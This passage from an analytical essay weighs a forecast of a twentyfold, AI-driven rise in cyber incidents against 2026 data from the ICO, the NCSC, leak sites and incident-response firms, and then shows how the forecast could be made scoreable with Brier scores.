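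Ransomware reports to the ICO fell while the number of British victims on leak sites rose. The two series may measure different things. Some gangs steal data and demand money without locking any files, and the ICO may classify those cases as "other" cyber incidents, the category with most of the new reports. A ransomware forecast could therefore prove wrong by the ICO's figures but right by Sophos's.

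New Zealand's total fell, but it included three "highly significant" incidents, the first in that category since the 2021/22 financial year. A rise from zero to three can't be expressed as a multiple. The quarter ended only seven weeks after the forecast, so it is mainly useful as a baseline.

The British NCSC's figures for 2026 are harder to use. *Understanding the threat* (2026) says the NCSC's latest annual review covers September 2025 to August 2026. Nearly half of that period came before Raheja's forecast, and all of it before October. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the agency managed over 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the 12 months to May 2026, about 75 per cent of them linked to hostile states. But Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks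 on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) attributes all 200 to hostile states and says they happened within five months.

Telecompaper's version gives about 150 state-linked incidents a year, while Computer Weekly's gives 480. The lower figure is more plausible, since the NCSC helped with only 429 incidents of all kinds in the year to August 2025. A reader who compared the two figures could wrongly conclude that state-linked incidents had tripled.

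### What the response companies saw in October

Companies that discover a break-in often hire an incident response firm to remove the intruder and work out what happened. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 response, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, which many in the industry call "Black October". Most of the firms reported large increases, many between 30 and 100 per cent.

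| Company | What it counted | Compared with | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls for response teams from regular customers | Not stated | 5 times |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | October 2025 | 3 times |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Not stated | 3 times |
| Cisco | Incidents | 2026 average | Over 2 times |
| Kroll | Incidents | October 2025 | 1.72 times |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or a similar period | About 1.67 times each |
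| LevelBlue | Incidents | October 2025 | 1.60 times |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | October 2025 | 1.41 times |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | October 2025 | 1.27 times |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents | October 2025 | No change |

In *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, Kobie (2026) summarised the survey as showing that breaches had doubled, but a doubling is the top of the common range.

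The two counts of calls and requests are among the three largest, which is probably not a coincidence. On 21 October European governments took websites offline because researchers using AI had found old flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Sabin (2026) reported in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* that customers then flooded the security company Armadin with requests to check whether they were exposed. Its staff spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work. A worried customer's call adds to demand but is an incident only if somebody has broken in.

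Victims may also call several companies about the same break-in. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said the company rejected as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. If each of those victims then called four more companies and the last one accepted, the industry would record five requests for each break-in.

The number of victims turned away is an even worse guide to the number of incidents. Suppose a company can take 100 cases a month and receives 102 requests, so it rejects two. If requests rise by 37 per cent to 140, it rejects 40, which is a twentyfold rise in rejections.

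Cases also take more work. Sophos had no more incidents than a year earlier, but its billable hours rose 23 per cent. At Palo Alto Networks, some investigations that one consultant could once have handled now need five to 20 people, according to Sabin. If incidents rose by 60 per cent and each took 23 per cent more time, the workload would nearly double. Few companies keep half their specialists free to absorb such an increase, so they could run out of staff long before incidents rose twentyfold.

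Like the NCSC's total, a response company's case count is weak evidence against an extreme rise once its staff are fully occupied. Counts from the ICO and the leak sites are more useful here because they don't depend on whether a victim could hire a response company. Their growth is similar to the median growth in the companies' counts, which suggests that staff shortages are not hiding a much larger rise.

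Some criminals may be short of staff too. Segal described an American company that agreed to pay a ransom, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. This is one anecdote, but it supports the idea that negotiation limits how many break-ins a gang can profit from.

### Unit 42's fourfold caseload

The largest recent increase in cases, as opposed to calls, comes from Unit 42. EconoTimes' *AI-Driven Incidents Add Pressure as Companies Prepare for Post-Quantum Security* reported on 3 December that Unit 42's caseload had quadrupled and that investigations were taking longer. The article does not state the period of the increase, how many clients Unit 42 had gained, or whether "caseload" means new cases or all cases open at one time.

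That last distinction matters because the number of open cases equals the rate of new cases multiplied by how long each one lasts. If ten cases arrive each week and each takes four weeks, 40 are open at any time. If both figures double, to 20 cases a week and eight weeks each, 160 are open, which is four times as many even though incidents have only doubled.

The whole rise is unlikely to have come in a few weeks. At the end of October, Troy Bettencourt, who leads the company's response teams, told Sabin that demand had climbed "by double digits" over six weeks. If he meant a percentage, demand less than doubled in that time, so the rest of Unit 42's rise, at least a doubling, must have come before mid-September or during November.

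Unit 42's caseload was also growing before the surge. It handled more than 500 attacks in 2024, according to Palo Alto Networks' *2025 global incident response report on demand*. Its next annual report, which the company announced in *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), drew on more than 750. That is roughly 1.5-fold growth, some of it probably due to new clients. If the same growth continued for another year and cases took 1.5 times as long, a figure invented for illustration, the number of open cases would be 2.25 times as large. A further 1.8-fold rise from new attacks would then be enough to make it four times as large. A fourfold caseload could therefore fit with the smaller rises elsewhere.

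Another "4x" in the February announcement refers to how much faster attacks had become over the past year, not to the size of the caseload.

### A late surge or a few busy firms

On the reading most favourable to Raheja, the rise has only just begun because criminals needed time to get suitable models and learn to use them. In July, researchers told Axios in *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that restricted access, high costs and a lack of incentive to change methods were becoming smaller obstacles. Underground markets were selling AI models without safeguards, and hackers were adding AI to their existing routines instead of trying to automate whole attacks. Kapko reported that by late August Unit 42 was already seeing the first waves of attacks by AI agents. An October surge fits this sequence.

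The leak-site counts also point to a late rise. Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, put the worldwide increase for 2026 so far at close to 25 per cent, but October's count was nearly two-thirds higher than a year earlier. Most earlier months must therefore have had smaller increases.

In Britain, though, the number of victims rose steadily all year, and Rapid7 called the increase in its own count "a year-long climb". Ransomware gangs also tend to become more active in autumn after a quiet summer, which could inflate Cisco's comparison with the 2026 average but not comparisons with October 2025. Pilling listed AI as one of several causes of the broader threat and attributed most of the leak-site surge to three gangs, Qilin, The Gentlemen and n0n. Their increased activity may have little to do with a new model.

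Incidents were most likely about one and a half to two times as frequent in October as a year earlier, and calls and caseloads rose by more. Demand at a few firms may have made the surge look larger than it was. That would explain the threefold to fivefold figures fairly well, but not why eight of the 13 companies reported rises of between 1.27-fold and a little over twofold, or why leak sites had a record month. Part of the increase may be minor break-ins, since Rapid7's number of severe incidents stayed level.

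A late surge of this size would leave the year's total far short of a twentyfold rise. If incidents stayed at their old monthly average from March to September and then doubled from October to February, the total would be 1.42 times the previous year's. If October was 1.67 times the old average instead, a twentyfold total would require about 58 times the old average in each of the four remaining months. Incidents would have to grow by 86 per cent a month from that October level for the monthly rate alone to reach twenty times the old average by February.

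Raheja may have meant twenty times the 2024 count, which would be four times the 2025 count. In that case, October's count should have been 2.5 times the old level if he meant the final rate, or 4.3 times if he meant the year's total. Sygnia's and Wiz's figures fall between these two, GuidePoint's is higher, and the median company's is well below both.

### How other forecasters put it

Raheja was unusual in giving a number. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued an alert that AI would fundamentally transform cyber attack and defence. Martin reported that the alert included the line "The timeline is not years, it is months." Neither the alert nor Horne's November warning of an "unprecedented rise" in British incidents included a multiple.

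| Forecast | How much | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phil Venables, October 2025 | Not stated | Three, six or 12 months | "Definitely" |
| Raheja, February 2026 | More than twentyfold | The coming year | "Could" |
| Five Eyes, June 2026 | "Fundamentally" | Months, not years | Stated as fact |
| NCSC, November 2026 | "Unprecedented" | The coming months | "Real prospect" |
| NCSC, November 2026 | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure | 2028 | "Highly likely" |

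Venables, a security executive, made his forecast in Axios' *AI is about to supercharge cyberattacks* (2025). The last of his three dates was October 2026, so he could fairly say that Black October proved him right. But he set no threshold, so a much smaller surge might also have counted.

Horne's "unprecedented rise" would have to exceed any earlier increase, but it is unclear whether that means in percentage terms or in the number of extra incidents. Nationally significant incidents previously rose from 89 to 204, an increase of 115, or 129 per cent. A further rise to 330 would be a record in absolute terms, with 126 extra incidents, but an increase of only 62 per cent.

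The NCSC's forecast for 2028 is the easiest of its warnings to score, because it describes a particular kind of event, sets a date and uses a recognised term for probability, "highly likely". In British intelligence assessments, that term normally means about 80 to 90 per cent. The remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as AI-powered malware. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) shortens the forecast to the UK "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", which leaves out the probability and the reference to ransomware.

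Raheja's forecast is better than most of these in one respect, because an ordinary bad year could not produce a twentyfold rise. The Five Eyes alert, by contrast, is compatible with almost any increase.

### A version that could be scored

To score a forecast, people who disagree about AI must be able to agree afterwards on whether it came true. They need to know whose incidents it covers, what counts as one, what earlier period to compare with, when the period ends, and how confident the forecaster was. For British organisations, Raheja's forecast might become:

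There is a 5 per cent chance that the figures the ICO has published by 30 September 2027 will show at least twenty times as many cyber incidents between 1 April 2026 and 31 March 2027 as in the previous 12 months.

The dates are seven weeks later than Raheja's to match the ICO's quarters. The publication deadline leaves time for late reports and corrections, and the ICO's category defines what counts as a cyber incident. The 5 per cent is only an example, since Raheja gave no probability.

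Raheja may have been thinking of HPE instead. The forecast could then cover incidents that compromised HPE's data or systems, counting only equipment that HPE monitored in both years so that its purchase of Juniper would not affect the comparison. Raheja could check the result, but outsiders could not unless HPE published it.

The number of Unit 42's cases would be a poor measure of a twentyfold rise because it depends on how many clients and investigators Unit 42 has. The number of victims named on leak sites would be better, though gangs choose whom to name and Pilling himself called the data an "imperfect metric".

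The claim that the rise is "due to" generative AI should be forecast separately or dropped, because two people could agree on the number of incidents and still disagree about how many AI caused.

The Brier score, a common way to score probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If incidents do not rise twentyfold, a forecaster who gave 5 per cent scores 0.0025 and one who gave 60 per cent scores 0.36. If they do, the scores are 0.90 and 0.16. A forecast that incidents "could" rise twentyfold can't be scored this way because it gives no probability.

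A forecast with only one threshold leaves out much of what the forecaster knows. For example, Raheja could have given a 70 per cent chance that incidents would at least double, a 20 per cent chance of a fivefold rise and a 3 per cent chance of a twentyfold one. A company deciding how many analysts to hire would learn more from those three numbers than from the most extreme possibility alone.

Sabin reported that some defenders expect the current struggle to last 12 to 18 months, well past the forecast's deadline of February 2027. If incidents rose twentyfold by the end of 2027 instead, Raheja would have been right about the scale of the danger but wrong about the date, and a company that had followed the forecast would have prepared early.
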